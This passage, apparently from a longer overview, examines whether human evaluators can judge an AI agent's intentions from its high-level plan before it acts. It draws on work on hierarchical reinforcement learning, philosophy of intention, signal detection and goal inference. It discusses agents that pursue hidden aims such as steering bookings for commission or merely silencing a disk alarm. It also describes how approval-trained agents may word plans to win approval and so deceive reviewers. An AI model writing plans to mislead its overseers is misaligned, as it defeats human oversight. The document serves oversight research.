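# Can human evaluators judge an AI agent's intentions from its high-level plan, without watching it act?

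## What does it mean to judge an agent's intentions from its plan?

An AI agent is a system that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. Some agents write a short plan before they act, with steps such as "book the flight" or "go to the stairs", and a person may have to decide whether the agent should go ahead. Because the agent hasn't acted yet, the person can judge its intentions only from the plan. How far to trust that judgment depends partly on whether the agent will do what the plan lists and partly on whether the person can tell a good plan from a bad one. The relevant research is spread across reinforcement learning, the philosophy of action, the psychology of detection and, more recently, user studies of agents built on language models.

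### Agents, actions and plans

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. The agent's primitive actions are the smallest actions it can take, such as moving a pointer, pressing a key or sending a request to another program. For a robot, they would be movements of the joints. Booking one flight may take hundreds of primitive actions, more than most people would want to read. An abstract action is a named unit that stands for many primitive actions, such as "find a flight", "book the flight", "reserve a hotel" or "send the itinerary to the team". A plan is a series of abstract actions that is available before the agent acts. It can also be a tree, in which "book the flight" branches into "choose a fare" and "pay". The execution is what the agent then does, click by click, and the trajectory is the full record of it. The evaluator is the person who judges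 the agent, and the plan display is the text, diagram or image that shows the evaluator the plan.

A primitive action is a small step, but it can have large consequences. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) contrast clicks and keystrokes with programmatic actions such as a shell command, a typed instruction to the operating system that can alter files or contact outside services in a single call. They add that a click can also be dangerous if it confirms a deletion. The number of steps in a plan is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent is about to change.

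Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, formalizes abstract actions as options. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the option may start. The option policy π gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs. The termination function β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. For "book the flight", I would contain the states in which the agent has found a fare and has a payment card. The policy π would produce the clicks and keystrokes, and β would equal 1 on the airline's confirmation page and, in a careful design, on a page that reports a declined card. A high-level policy chooses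 among the options. If each option runs until it stops, this policy can make a handful of decisions in place of hundreds of primitive steps, which makes both learning and planning much more efficient.

Two details of this formalism matter to an evaluator. First, Klissarov and colleagues distinguish an option from its identifier, which may be a goal or an index number, so a readable name doesn't guarantee what the option's policy π does. Second, a high-level policy differs from a plan because it picks each option when the previous one ends, so the full sequence need not exist before the agent starts acting.

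### Competence, goals and conduct elsewhere

Suppose that in the Lisbon plan, the agent reserves a hotel before it checks when the conference starts. An evaluator who objects to this is judging competence, meaning whether these steps, in this order, would get the traveller there on the right day. The evaluator can judge that with some knowledge of travel, without forming an opinion about the agent's intentions.

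An evaluator may instead ask what goal the plan serves. The traveller wants a convenient trip at a fair price, but an agent that steers purchases towards a booking site because the site pays a commission could produce the same four steps, all of them sound. The evaluator has to infer the goal from the steps, and even a flawless plan offers no reassurance about that goal. Judging what the agent would do in other situations is harder still, such as when it has access to the company's bank account instead of one card, or when nobody reviews its plans, because a plan for one trip is only a single observation of the agent.

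Judging an agent's competence is easily confused with judging its intentions, partly because most existing user studies test whether people notice faulty plans. A good result in such a study is evidence that people can judge competence. Whether the same people would object to a competent plan for an unwanted goal needs a separate test.

### Why means and side effects belong to intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman gives the account that best explains why a plan should be evidence of intention. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) argues that intentions, unlike desires, are typically parts of larger plans, which people use to coordinate their activities over time and with one another. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and want to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one. Intending both would be irrational, because the parts of a plan must be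 jointly possible given what the planner believes. Bratman's next book (1987) treats these plans as partial, meaning that the planner settles some things and leaves others open.

On this account, an agent intends the means as well as the end. In Bratman's example, a runner intends to run a marathon and must reach the track by 9 a.m. to do so. The runner intends to be there by nine, though only as a means, and shows this by being ready to work out how to get there. The runner also expects the race to wear down a pair of sneakers. Bratman denies that the runner intends this, since the runner has no inclination to look for ways to wear them down. But the runner may wear them down intentionally, most clearly if the shoes are a family heirloom and the runner notices the damage while running.

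The same distinctions apply to the trip. An agent that needs the traveller's passport number to buy a ticket intends to obtain it, and will look for it, perhaps in the traveller's mailbox. If the booking site then keeps the number on file, that is a side effect. An evaluator would want to know about both before approving the plan, so for the purpose of approval, an intention consists of the goal, the means the agent is set on using and the side effects it accepts. This definition is broader than Bratman's, which excludes effects the agent merely foresees. Philosophers have not settled where to draw the line between intended effects and side effects. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, takes the puzzle of known but apparently unintended side effects as a reason to treat intention as a relation between an agent, an action and an alternative to that action. If Peet is right, a plan that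 lists only the chosen steps omits part of the intention, because it leaves out the alternatives the agent chose them over.

There is also an engineering reason to count side effects when judging an agent's intentions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The robot's objective omits the vase, which amounts to indifference to it. An evaluator who asked only about the goal would get the true and harmless answer "move the box" and miss the risk to the vase.

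Bratman observes that people plan at a level of abstraction suited to their skills. A skilled basketball player who intends a jump shot knows that it involves stopping on the left foot, but need not intend that part separately. Competent planners leave out such detail, so its absence from a plan is no sign of concealment. The omitted detail can still matter, for example if the player has recently injured that foot. Bratman also notes that "plan" can mean an abstract structure or the state of mind of having a plan, and he uses it for the state of mind. A plan displayed on a screen is neither, so although his account supports inferring what an agent intends from the plan it has, inferring that plan from the displayed text needs support from somewhere else.

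### Where the proposal came from

The idea of overseeing agents through their abstract actions goes back at least to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, though its argument differed from the one people now tend to make. Amodei and colleagues were concerned with what they called scalable oversight. The best judge of an office-cleaning robot might be a user who spends a few hours inspecting the result, but nobody can do that for every training run, and easier checks, such as looking for visible dirt, reward a robot that hides the mess. They thought hierarchical reinforcement learning was a promising approach. A top-level agent would take a few highly abstract actions, each lasting a long time, and would delegate them to sub-agents, which could delegate further until the lowest level took primitive actions. Each level would reward the one below for completing its work. The top-level agent might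 then learn from very sparse human feedback, since it would not have to learn the details, while the sub-agents received plenty of reward from the levels above them.

That argument is about how much feedback people have to give, not whether they can learn the agent's goals by reading the top level. Elsewhere, the paper suggests that designers might train an agent so that an outside observer can easily infer its goal, but the observer would infer it from the agent's actions, not from a plan.

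Klissarov and colleagues count interpretability among the benefits of hierarchical methods. They cite the 2016 paper on why interpretability will matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people want them to pursue. In their example, an observer learns little from the forces at a navigating robot's joints but can follow and correct a plan to "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor". They caution that not every hierarchical algorithm produces interpretable behaviour and, drawing a comparison with programming, that abstraction can reveal the broad picture while obscuring important details. Their case was plausible but untested, since neither passage rests on an experiment with human evaluators.

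Chen and colleagues list five recurring mechanisms for overseeing agents that use computers. One is plan preview, in which the user sees the intended workflow before any consequential step. The others are confirmation of single steps (which designers can combine with a preview), a way to pause the agent or take over, explanations of actions, and a preference for actions that the user can undo. In many of these agents, a language model writes the plan in ordinary prose, so evaluators don't have to interpret options known only by number. But while a high-level policy by definition selects the options that run, a prose plan controls what the agent does only if someone builds the agent that way.

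### How to measure reliability

Approving a plan is a form of human oversight, and there is broad agreement that oversight should count as effective only if it changes what happens. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly asks for a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. Gaube and colleagues add that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise when to intervene and the power to do so, and they warn of an illusion of control where people carry responsibility without that power. An evaluator who is asked to approve a plan has that power, since they can refuse, but there is doubt about whether they understand enough to recognise when they should.

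Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose to study this with signal detection theory, a framework for judgements based on noisy evidence. Here, each plan gives the evaluator a weaker or stronger impression that something is wrong. Bad plans give a stronger impression on average, but some good plans seem worse than some bad ones, so the evaluator has to set a threshold, called a criterion, and object to any plan that exceeds it. The hit rate is the share of bad plans the evaluator objects to, the false-alarm rate is the share of good plans the evaluator objects to, and discrimination is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate.

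An invented example shows why all of this is necessary. Four evaluators each see the same 100 plans, of which 10 are bad.

| Evaluator | Objects to bad plans (of 10) | Objects to good plans (of 90) | Approval rate | Correct verdicts | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 90% | 0 |
| Ben objects to ten plans at random | 1 | 9 | 90% | 82% | 0 |
| Carla reads well | 9 | 1 | 90% | 98% | 0.89 |
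| Dev is suspicious | 9 | 45 | 46% | 54% | 0.40 |

Ben and Carla approve plans at the same rate, yet Ben's verdicts are worthless and Carla's are excellent. The share of correct verdicts is also misleading, because it ranks Ana, who never reads anything, far above Dev, who catches nine bad plans in ten. According to OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, simple accuracy measures often mix up how well a judge can tell two states of the world apart with how readily the judge responds one way. When a judge has zero discrimination, approval provides no information about whether a plan is good or bad. One plan in ten is bad overall, and so is one in ten of the plans Ana or Ben approves. Among the plans Dev approves, 1 in 46 is bad.

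Researchers often report a more refined measure, d′, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes as the distance between the means of the two distributions of evidence. For bell curves of equal width, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Dev's rates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a d′ of about 1.28, as would rates of 0.5 and 0.1. Someone with those lower rates would distinguish between plans as well as Dev does but would need stronger evidence before objecting. Training or a change of instructions might remove that difference.

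None of these measures establishes which plans are bad. Langer and colleagues encounter this problem in detecting unfair outputs, because researchers must first choose a standard of fairness, which they don't have to do for simple inaccuracy. Judging intentions poses a similar problem. An experimenter who deletes a step from a plan knows that the plan is faulty, but to score judgements of intention, the experimenter must know what the agent actually intended.

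### Four conditions

Whether an evaluator can judge an agent's intentions from its plan depends on four conditions.

1. The plan carries information about the goal.
2. The evaluator reads that information correctly.
3. The plan governs execution.
4. Nothing has selected the plan for its effect on the evaluator.

The Lisbon plan fails the first condition if an honest agent and a commission-seeking one would both write it. It fails the second if it includes "book through the partner site" and the traveller takes this for a convenience. It fails the third if the agent writes the plan and then does something else, or if the top-level agent follows the plan but a sub-agent's actions do not serve the top-level goal, a problem Amodei and colleagues foresaw.

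Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, explain what goes wrong with the fourth. They argue that explanations of AI decisions should inform people and never aim to convince them, because a developer who optimises explanations merely to convince is in effect training the system to deceive whenever it has made a mistake. The same reasoning applies to plans. If a developer rewards an agent each time a user approves its plan, wording that wins approval will become more common, whatever the agent goes on to do and even if nobody intends it.

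Let v be the share of agents with unwanted intentions whose plans contain some sign of them. Let h be the rate at which the evaluator objects to plans with such a sign, and f the rate for plans without one. If the plans of well-behaved agents never contain the sign, the hit rate is vh + (1 − v)f and the false-alarm rate is f. Discrimination, the difference between the two, is v(h − f). With v = 0.6, h = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it is 0.42. If training on approval then removes the sign from most of the plans that had it, so that v drops to 0.1, discrimination falls to 0.07, even though the evaluator reads plans as well as before. Uninformative plans and plans that the agent ignores also lower v, while poor reading lowers h − f. A user study that puts a visible flaw into every bad plan sets v to 1, so it measures h − f, which is an upper limit on what the same evaluators could achieve with agents whose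 plans do not always reveal their intentions.

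## What can a high-level plan reveal about intent, and what must it leave out?

Suppose an agent manages a company's file server and the disk is almost full. It proposes to list the large files, archive the old ones (copy them to cheaper storage and delete the originals), and check the free space. This plan could come from an agent that wants to free space without harming anyone's work, or from one that only wants the free-space reading to pass the level at which an alarm stops and doesn't care what happens to the files. The plan helps an evaluator only to the extent that these two agents would tend to write different plans, and a high-level plan leaves out many of the details in which they differ.

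### One plan, many trajectories

*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance, 2024) defines abstraction through a refinement mapping, which maps each high-level action to a small program of lower-level actions that would carry it out, and each high-level condition to a formula about the low-level state of the world. In the paper's example, a shipment travels from a warehouse to a café. "Deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and then getting a signature. "Take route A" stands for driving to a certain junction and then to the end of the route, using any open road on each leg. Someone who reads "take route A" in a plan learns that the shipment will pass through the junction, but not which roads it will take.

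A plan therefore corresponds to the set of all trajectories that would count as carrying it out. *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning* (2018) turns this idea into a search method for robots. The search begins with a plan containing a single operator, "act", which covers every possible sequence of primitive actions. It then narrows the set by replacing one operator at a time with something more specific. "Act" would be a truthful plan for any agent, but an evaluator would learn nothing from it. The storage plan is more informative because it excludes, for instance, every trajectory in which the agent buys a bigger disk. But if the server holds 40 files that someone might call old, there are 2⁴⁰ ways, or about a trillion, to choose which of them to archive, without counting the agent's other choices.

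The same low-level behavior can also fit more than one high-level description. Suppose the vocabulary contains "archive a file", which an agent can do by compressing the file or moving it to another disk, and "take a file away from another team", which it can do by moving or deleting the file. Moving a file then fits both descriptions, and only one of them would worry an evaluator. Banihashemi and colleagues give conditions that rule this out. A sequence that completes one abstract action must not also complete, or begin, a different one; a completed abstract action must not be able to continue; and every abstract action must involve at least one low-level action. Under these conditions, any trajectory that some series of abstract actions could produce has exactly one high-level description, so abstraction is a many-to-one map from trajectories to plans. An engineer can check the conditions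 in a formal system, but a plan in ordinary prose has no such guarantee, and its writer has some freedom in how to describe the same conduct.

### What drops out of a step

The most obvious things a high-level plan leaves out are parameters, the specific details of each step. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot's shortest plan uses the nearest leaves, which are poor ones left at the bottom of a cupboard, but the user was hoping for good ones. They call a stated goal misaligned with the user's real goal if some sequence of actions achieves the stated goal without achieving the real one. By the same test, an evaluator can safely approve a step in a plan without its details only if every way of filling them in would be acceptable. "Archive the old ones" fails this test because "old" could mean untouched for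 five years or since last week.

A high-level plan also leaves out the order of actions within a step. The storage agent might copy a file, check the copy against the original and then delete the original, or it might delete the original as soon as copying starts. Both count as archiving, and their results differ only when a copy goes wrong.

A well-built abstraction protects the evaluator from some surprises. Banihashemi and colleagues call an abstraction sound if, roughly, whenever the high-level description implies that a plan can run and will bring about some condition, there is a sequence of low-level actions that runs and brings it about. In a sound abstraction, all the ways of carrying out a plan agree on every condition that has a high-level name. However, the guarantee covers only those named conditions. If "enough free space" is a high-level condition and "another program has lost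 its input file" isn't, a sound abstraction treats a careful run and a careless one as the same. A plan can therefore leave out side effects even when nobody has been dishonest or made an engineering error. A high-level word can also cover more than its reader expects. In the shipping example, a shipment has "priority" if it is an express shipment or if the weather is bad.

Most plans also omit what the agent will do if a step fails. If a file is locked or the archive is full, the agent could skip the file, ask someone or force the deletion. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that plan only part of the way, then plan again when they reach the end of that plan or a state it did not include. If an agent works like this, the evaluator has approved only its first plan and has not seen the later plans that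 determine how it responds to a failure.

The reason for a step may matter most. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) build simplified graphs of an agent's behaviour from observations. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, they point out that "why" can ask what caused an action or what the action was for. A robot moves north because it is south of the delivery area and has the part, which is a cause, while a cook boils water to make spaghetti, which is a purpose. A bare list of steps doesn't state purposes, though a later step can suggest what an earlier one was for. The storage plan ends with "check the free space", which doesn't distinguish the two agents, because a careful agent would check this at the end and free space is the only thing the other agent wants.

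The choice of categories in a description determines which purposes it can reveal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a toy agent at a traffic light that always goes up on green, which earns it a reward, and always goes left on yellow. Yellow shows about half the time and green about one time in twenty. A description that combined the two colours would show the agent going up in only one case in eleven, so its consistent pursuit of the reward would look occasional and arbitrary. They note that the easiest explanation to follow may be so simplified that it misleads. The most reliable one, they add, might be a detailed breakdown of the agent's code, which hardly any evaluator could use.

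### Inferring a goal from a plan

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much the remaining information is worth:

P(goal | plan) ∝ P(plan | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the evaluator's prior, the probability they gave the goal before seeing the plan. P(plan | goal), the likelihood, is the probability that an agent with that goal would write this plan. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the evaluator multiplies the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then scales the results to add up to 1. Researchers call this inverse planning because it reasons backwards from an agent's actions to its goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), for example, applies the rule to each move of an animated character.

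Suppose the evaluator of the storage plan starts out 95% confident that the agent wants to free space safely and 5% confident that it only wants the reading to pass. An agent with the safe goal writes the three-step plan with probability 0.6, and an agent with the other goal writes it with probability 0.5. After reading the plan, the evaluator's probability that the agent only wants the reading to pass is (0.05 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.025 / 0.595, or about 4.2%, which is only slightly lower than the original 5%.

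The agent then starts to archive, and the evaluator sees it delete files without checking whether any program is using them. Suppose an agent with the safe goal would do this with probability 0.02, and an agent with the other goal with probability 0.6. The probability that the agent has the other goal rises to about 57%. Reading the plan multiplied the odds of that goal by five sixths, and seeing the deletion multiplied them by thirty. The agent is still following its plan, since "archive the old ones" covers deletion with or without the check.

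These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on where they come from. In inverse planning, the likelihoods usually come from a model of an approximately rational agent, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q). Q measures how good the action is as a step towards the goal, and β measures how consistently the agent picks good actions. If one action's Q is two units higher than another's, an agent with β = 1 takes it about 7 times as often, and an agent with β = 3 takes it about 400 times as often. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, so an observer can learn nothing about its goal from its actions. The more rational the observer assumes the agent is, the more strongly an action that serves a goal poorly counts as evidence against that goal.

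For this reason, it is hard to judge an agent's goal without also judging its competence. The 0.02 in the example is based on the assumption that agents with the safe goal hardly ever forget the check. If they carelessly skip it 30% of the time, the same deletion raises suspicion only to about 8%. An evaluator who doesn't know how competent the agent is can't tell whether the deletion came from malice, indifference or an ordinary mistake.

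The standard model accounts for unsystematic errors but leaves out other forms of approximate rationality, as *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses it, acknowledges. One systematic error is present bias, which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) represents by dividing the weight of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k sets the strength of the bias. An observer who expects random errors would misread an agent with this bias, because its errors consistently favour sooner rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that the usual models ignore how difficult planning is. They model agents that search for a plan within a limited budget, carry out what they have found and then continue planning. In one of their examples, an agent wants a blue gem and uses its first key on the nearest door, not realising that it should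 have collected two other keys first. It can never reach the gem, yet the method infers the right goal. A flawed plan can therefore still be good evidence of an agent's goal, provided that the observer has a realistic idea of how the agent makes mistakes.

Bayes' rule also divides belief only among the goals someone has proposed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues studied agents that cook onion soup in a simulated kitchen, and proposed three goals an agent might have: to start a pot, to add to it and to serve the soup. In one kitchen layout, an agent trained to work with people never reached a state where it could do any of these, and the graph did not explain its behaviour. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) tries to relax this restriction by proposing new goals as the agent acts. In a game of spelling words with blocks, placing an "i" on an "n" suggests "pink", but if the next move places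 a "t" on a "p", new guesses are needed. An evaluator who compares a safe goal with only one suspicious goal gives every other unwanted goal a probability of zero.

Models of rational action are also harder to apply to plans, because they rely on actions taking time or effort. An agent that only wants the reading to pass has no reason to spend time checking whether files are in use, so it tends not to. But writing "check whether files are in use" takes only a few words, whatever the agent wants. The likelihoods of a written step under two goals may therefore be much closer together than those of the action it describes.

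### The best score any evaluator could reach

The difference between the plans that two goals produce puts a ceiling on every evaluator, however skilled. Suppose the storage agent always writes one of three plans, with these invented probabilities:

| Plan | Goal: free space safely | Goal: make the reading pass |
|---|---|---|
| List large files, archive old ones, check free space | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Empty the temporary folder, check free space | 0.2 | 0.4 |
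| Ask owners, archive what they release, check free space | 0.2 | 0.1 |

If the two goals are equally likely, an evaluator's best strategy is to guess the goal that produces the proposed plan more often. Here, the evaluator guesses the unwanted goal when the agent proposes to empty the temporary folder and the safe goal otherwise. The evaluator is right with probability ½ × (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 0.6.

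The general form uses the total variation distance, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns. It runs from 0, when both goals produce the same plans equally often, to 1, when they never produce the same plan. The larger of two numbers p and q equals (p + q)/2 + |p − q|/2. Each column adds up to 1, so adding the larger numbers over all plans gives 1 + TV, and halving this gives the limit:

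best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2

In the table, TV is ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2, so the limit on accuracy is 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An evaluator can't exceed that limit without additional evidence, regardless of training, time or expertise. If all the agents have written the archiving plan and the two goals are again equally common, an evaluator who watches for the check could reach (1 + 0.58)/2, or 79%.

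TV also limits how well an evaluator can tell the two kinds of agent apart, whatever the prior. For any set of plans the evaluator decides to object to, the probability that an agent with the unwanted goal produces one of them is higher than the probability for an agent with the safe goal by at most TV. With the 95% prior, no plan in the table makes the unwanted goal more likely than the safe one, so the most accurate policy is to approve everything, as Ana did. An evaluator who fears a serious mistake might still object when the probability of the unwanted goal is 5%, but the archiving plan lowers that probability only to 4.2%, which would rarely change the decision.

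Showing evaluators a vaguer plan can only lower the limit on their accuracy or leave it unchanged. Suppose the agent writes "free up space, check free space" in place of either of the first two plans in the table. The probabilities of that wording under the two goals are 0.8 and 0.9, so TV falls to 0.1 and the limit falls to 55%. The two original plans were evidence for different goals, and merging them cancels part of that evidence. Splitting a step can help, but only if it reveals an action that is more likely under one goal than the other. One line about files in use might do that, while ten more lines about how the agent sorts the list of files would add nothing.

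### How long two goals can look alike

Researchers in a related field study how soon an agent's behaviour must reveal its goal. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst case distinctiveness (WCD), which is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin a best plan for at least two different goals. In the paper's example, a passenger enters an airport hall and heads either for the domestic gates on the left or for the international gates on the right. The shortest route to either takes six steps, and the passenger can take four of them straight ahead before having to turn, so the WCD is 4.

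The second half of the problem is to redesign the surroundings so that an observer can recognize goals earlier. A single barrier in front of the entrance forces the passenger to turn at once, which reduces the WCD to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. This result assumes that passengers always take a shortest route, that their moves have certain outcomes and that the observer sees everything. *Goal Recognition Design in Deterministic Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2019) relaxes some of these assumptions. If passengers may stray a little from the shortest route, the WCD of the original layout rises to 6 and the single barrier no longer helps, although three barriers do. If some of the floor has no sensors, a passenger can take five steps without revealing the destination.

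Their example of low-resolution sensors comes closest to a high-level plan. A passenger steps right and then forward. Someone who sees each step knows after the first one that the passenger is going to the international gates, because no shortest route to the domestic gates starts with a step right. A system that misses the first step and reports only the zone the passenger has entered can't identify the destination, since routes to both gates pass through that zone. The report leaves out the detail that reveals the passenger's goal. An abstract action can leave out the same kind of detail. Both storage agents "archive the old ones", so that description doesn't distinguish their goals.

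Evaluators who care about an agent's means as well as its goal need a stricter measure than WCD. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) describes one that measures how long any two plans can stay identical, whereas WCD measures this only for plans with different goals. The stricter measure matters when the storage agent's goal is harmless but evaluators don't know whether it will archive files or delete them to get there. The same framework can also redesign an environment to keep an agent's goals private.

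For plan approval, the equivalent of the barrier would be a rule that every storage plan must state how the agent treats files in use. But Keren and colleagues study keyhole recognition, in which the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on whether anyone is trying to work out its goal. A barrier works on passengers because a detour makes them walk further. A plan display is meant to be read, and an agent that takes the reader into account can fill in the required line without giving anything up.

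### What a plan can add to behaviour

Everything so far suggests that a plan is less informative than the trajectory. It can't carry more information about the agent's goal if anyone with the full record of the agent's actions could derive the plan from it. An ideal observer with that record could work out the plan, ignore everything else and do as well as someone who had only the plan. But a real observer might follow three lines of text and get lost in ten thousand clicks. The record also doesn't exist yet when the evaluator has to decide.

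A plan need not be a function of the trajectory. In the model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the goal shapes the plan and affects the action only through it. An observer who could see the agent's whole internal plan would learn nothing more about the goal by watching the agent carry it out, at least until it planned again. A trajectory is therefore not inherently better evidence of the goal than a plan. However, the plan in this model specifies what to do in each state the agent expects, which is far more detail than three abstract steps on a screen.

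A plan can include a step that the agent hasn't taken and may never take. "If a file is in use, leave it and tell the owner" indicates how the agent would handle a conflict, but if no file turns out to be in use, the trajectory contains no trace of that step. Similarly, a passenger who says at the airport entrance that they will turn right at the far end has told us, if they mean it, something we couldn't learn from watching their first four steps.

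A plan can also reveal which options the agent rejected. A storage agent that leaves the log folder alone may have decided that the auditors need the logs, or it may never have noticed the folder. Its trajectory could be identical in both cases. A plan that lists "empty the log folder" as an option considered and dropped distinguishes the two cases. It also includes the alternatives that, on Peet's contrastive account, are part of an intention.

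When a plan gives reasons for its steps, they separate the goal from side effects, which neither behaviour nor a bare list of steps can do reliably. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure an agent's intention to fulfil a desire by the probability that it will go on to fulfil it. By that measure, Bratman's marathon runner would appear to intend to wear down the sneakers, since that outcome is nearly certain. Mechergui and Sreedharan's tea robot faces the same problem when it tries to work out what its user wants. The user describes a full plan: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb up, take the good leaves, make the tea. The robot can conclude that the goal is among the facts the user expects to be true at the end, but these include both tea from good leaves and a ladder next to the cupboard. The steps don't show which of these the user cares about, so the robot may have to ask. It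 wouldn't need to if the user had said "Fetch the ladder to reach the good leaves."

The same arithmetic applies to a stated reason as to the rest of the plan. Suppose the storage agent adds that it will leave files in use alone because people depend on them. If an agent with the safe goal would write this with probability 0.9 and an agent with the other goal with probability 0.3, suspicion falls from 4.2% to about 1.4%. If both probabilities are 0.9, suspicion stays at 4.2%, even if the sentence sounds considerate.

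## Where does the displayed plan come from?

The evaluator saw the storage agent's plan as three lines of text. Those lines could have come from a part of the agent that instructs the rest, from a measurement of activity inside its neural network, from a language model that wrote them as prose, or from a log of how the agent treated other servers. The words might be identical in all four cases, but how strongly they constrain what the agent does next would depend on their source.

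A plan display can predict an agent's actions without helping to produce them, just as a barometer can predict rain without causing it. To find out whether the plan affects the agent's behaviour, a researcher has to change the plan and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) include this test in their definition of a causally represented plan in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They say a network causally represents a plan if a simple model can extract the network's future actions from its present internal state, and if altering that state changes the later actions in the way the simple model predicts.

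### Plans built into the architecture

The most direct way to connect a plan to action is to build an agent that can't act without a plan. *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes such an agent, called Director, which learns from camera images through reinforcement learning.

1. A world model compresses what the agent has seen so far into a list of 1,024 numbers, called the state, and learns to predict how the state will change. It includes a decoder that turns a state back into an image.
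2. A second network compresses states into short codes. Each code consists of eight choices among eight options, so there are about 17 million possible codes.
3. The manager, which is the high-level policy, picks one code every eight time steps. Director expands the code into a full state, and this is the goal.
4. The worker, which is the low-level policy, receives the current state and the goal, and chooses the primitive actions.

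The manager earns the reward for the task, plus a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The worker earns nothing for the task. At each step its reward is

r = (g · s) / m²

where g is the goal, s is the state the worker has just reached, and m is the length of whichever vector is longer. The reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the two vectors match in both direction and length. Training therefore pushes the worker towards whatever goal the manager has picked, and an evaluator who could read the goal would be reading an input that the worker uses.

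The decoder is useful because people can't interpret the 1,024 numbers directly. When the manager directs a four-legged robot through a maze, the decoded goals show a purple wall in the middle of the maze, then the object that gives the reward, then the brown wall behind that object. In Crafter, a survival game, the decoded goals show an inventory with more wood and stone and, as night falls, a cave or small island where the agent can hide from monsters.

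These images leave out information that a viewer would need. When Director controls a walking figure, the decoded goal shows a body leaning forward with both feet off the ground. Hafner and colleagues think the manager probably also requests a high forward speed, since the goal vector can contain velocities, but a still image can't show that. Each goal is also a complete state, and nothing marks which parts matter, so someone who sees a picture of a wall, a floor and an inventory has to guess. In another maze, the manager picks an image of the animation that plays whenever the agent collects the reward and is moved to a random location. A viewer who didn't know the game wouldn't know that this picture means "get the reward".

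Timing is a bigger obstacle to approval. The maze robot takes 50 primitive actions a second, and the manager picks a new goal every eight actions. That is one goal every 0.16 seconds, or 375 in a full episode. Like other high-level policies, the manager picks goals one at a time, so the display shows each goal as it is picked rather than a plan made in advance.

A developer can also choose to make the worker depend less on the goal. In a second version of Director, the worker receives the task reward as well, at half the weight of the goal reward. This closes the remaining performance gap with DreamerV2, a strong agent that has no hierarchy, so a developer who cares mainly about performance has a reason to do it. But the worker can then earn reward by pursuing the task in ways the goal image doesn't show.

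Hafner and colleagues write that Director doesn't try to address safety directly, but that decoding its goals provides some transparency. This may let people audit failures afterwards and, in some situations, intervene if a human or automated observer can monitor the goals. They looked at the decoded images themselves and did not test whether other people could judge the agent from them.

### Plans decoded from a network that nobody told to plan

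Most neural networks have no manager whose output a person could inspect. Researchers have therefore tried to find plans in the internal activity of ordinary networks, and much of this work uses the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes four boxes around a small grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to think ahead.

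In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. Its network has three layers and performs three rounds of computation before each move. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board, so the researchers knew where to look for information about a given square.

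Bush and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers. A probe takes the 32 numbers for one square and computes a weighted sum for each of five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never). One set of probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The correct labels came from what the agent went on to do. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Each probe has only 160 adjustable weights, so it has little capacity to work out a solution itself. As a further check, they also trained probes on the raw board, which did far worse than the probes that read the network.

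The predictions form mostly connected paths from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. The paths often have flaws, such as a missing arrow in the middle. The predictions improve if the agent has to stand still for five steps before it moves, which gives it 15 more rounds of computation.

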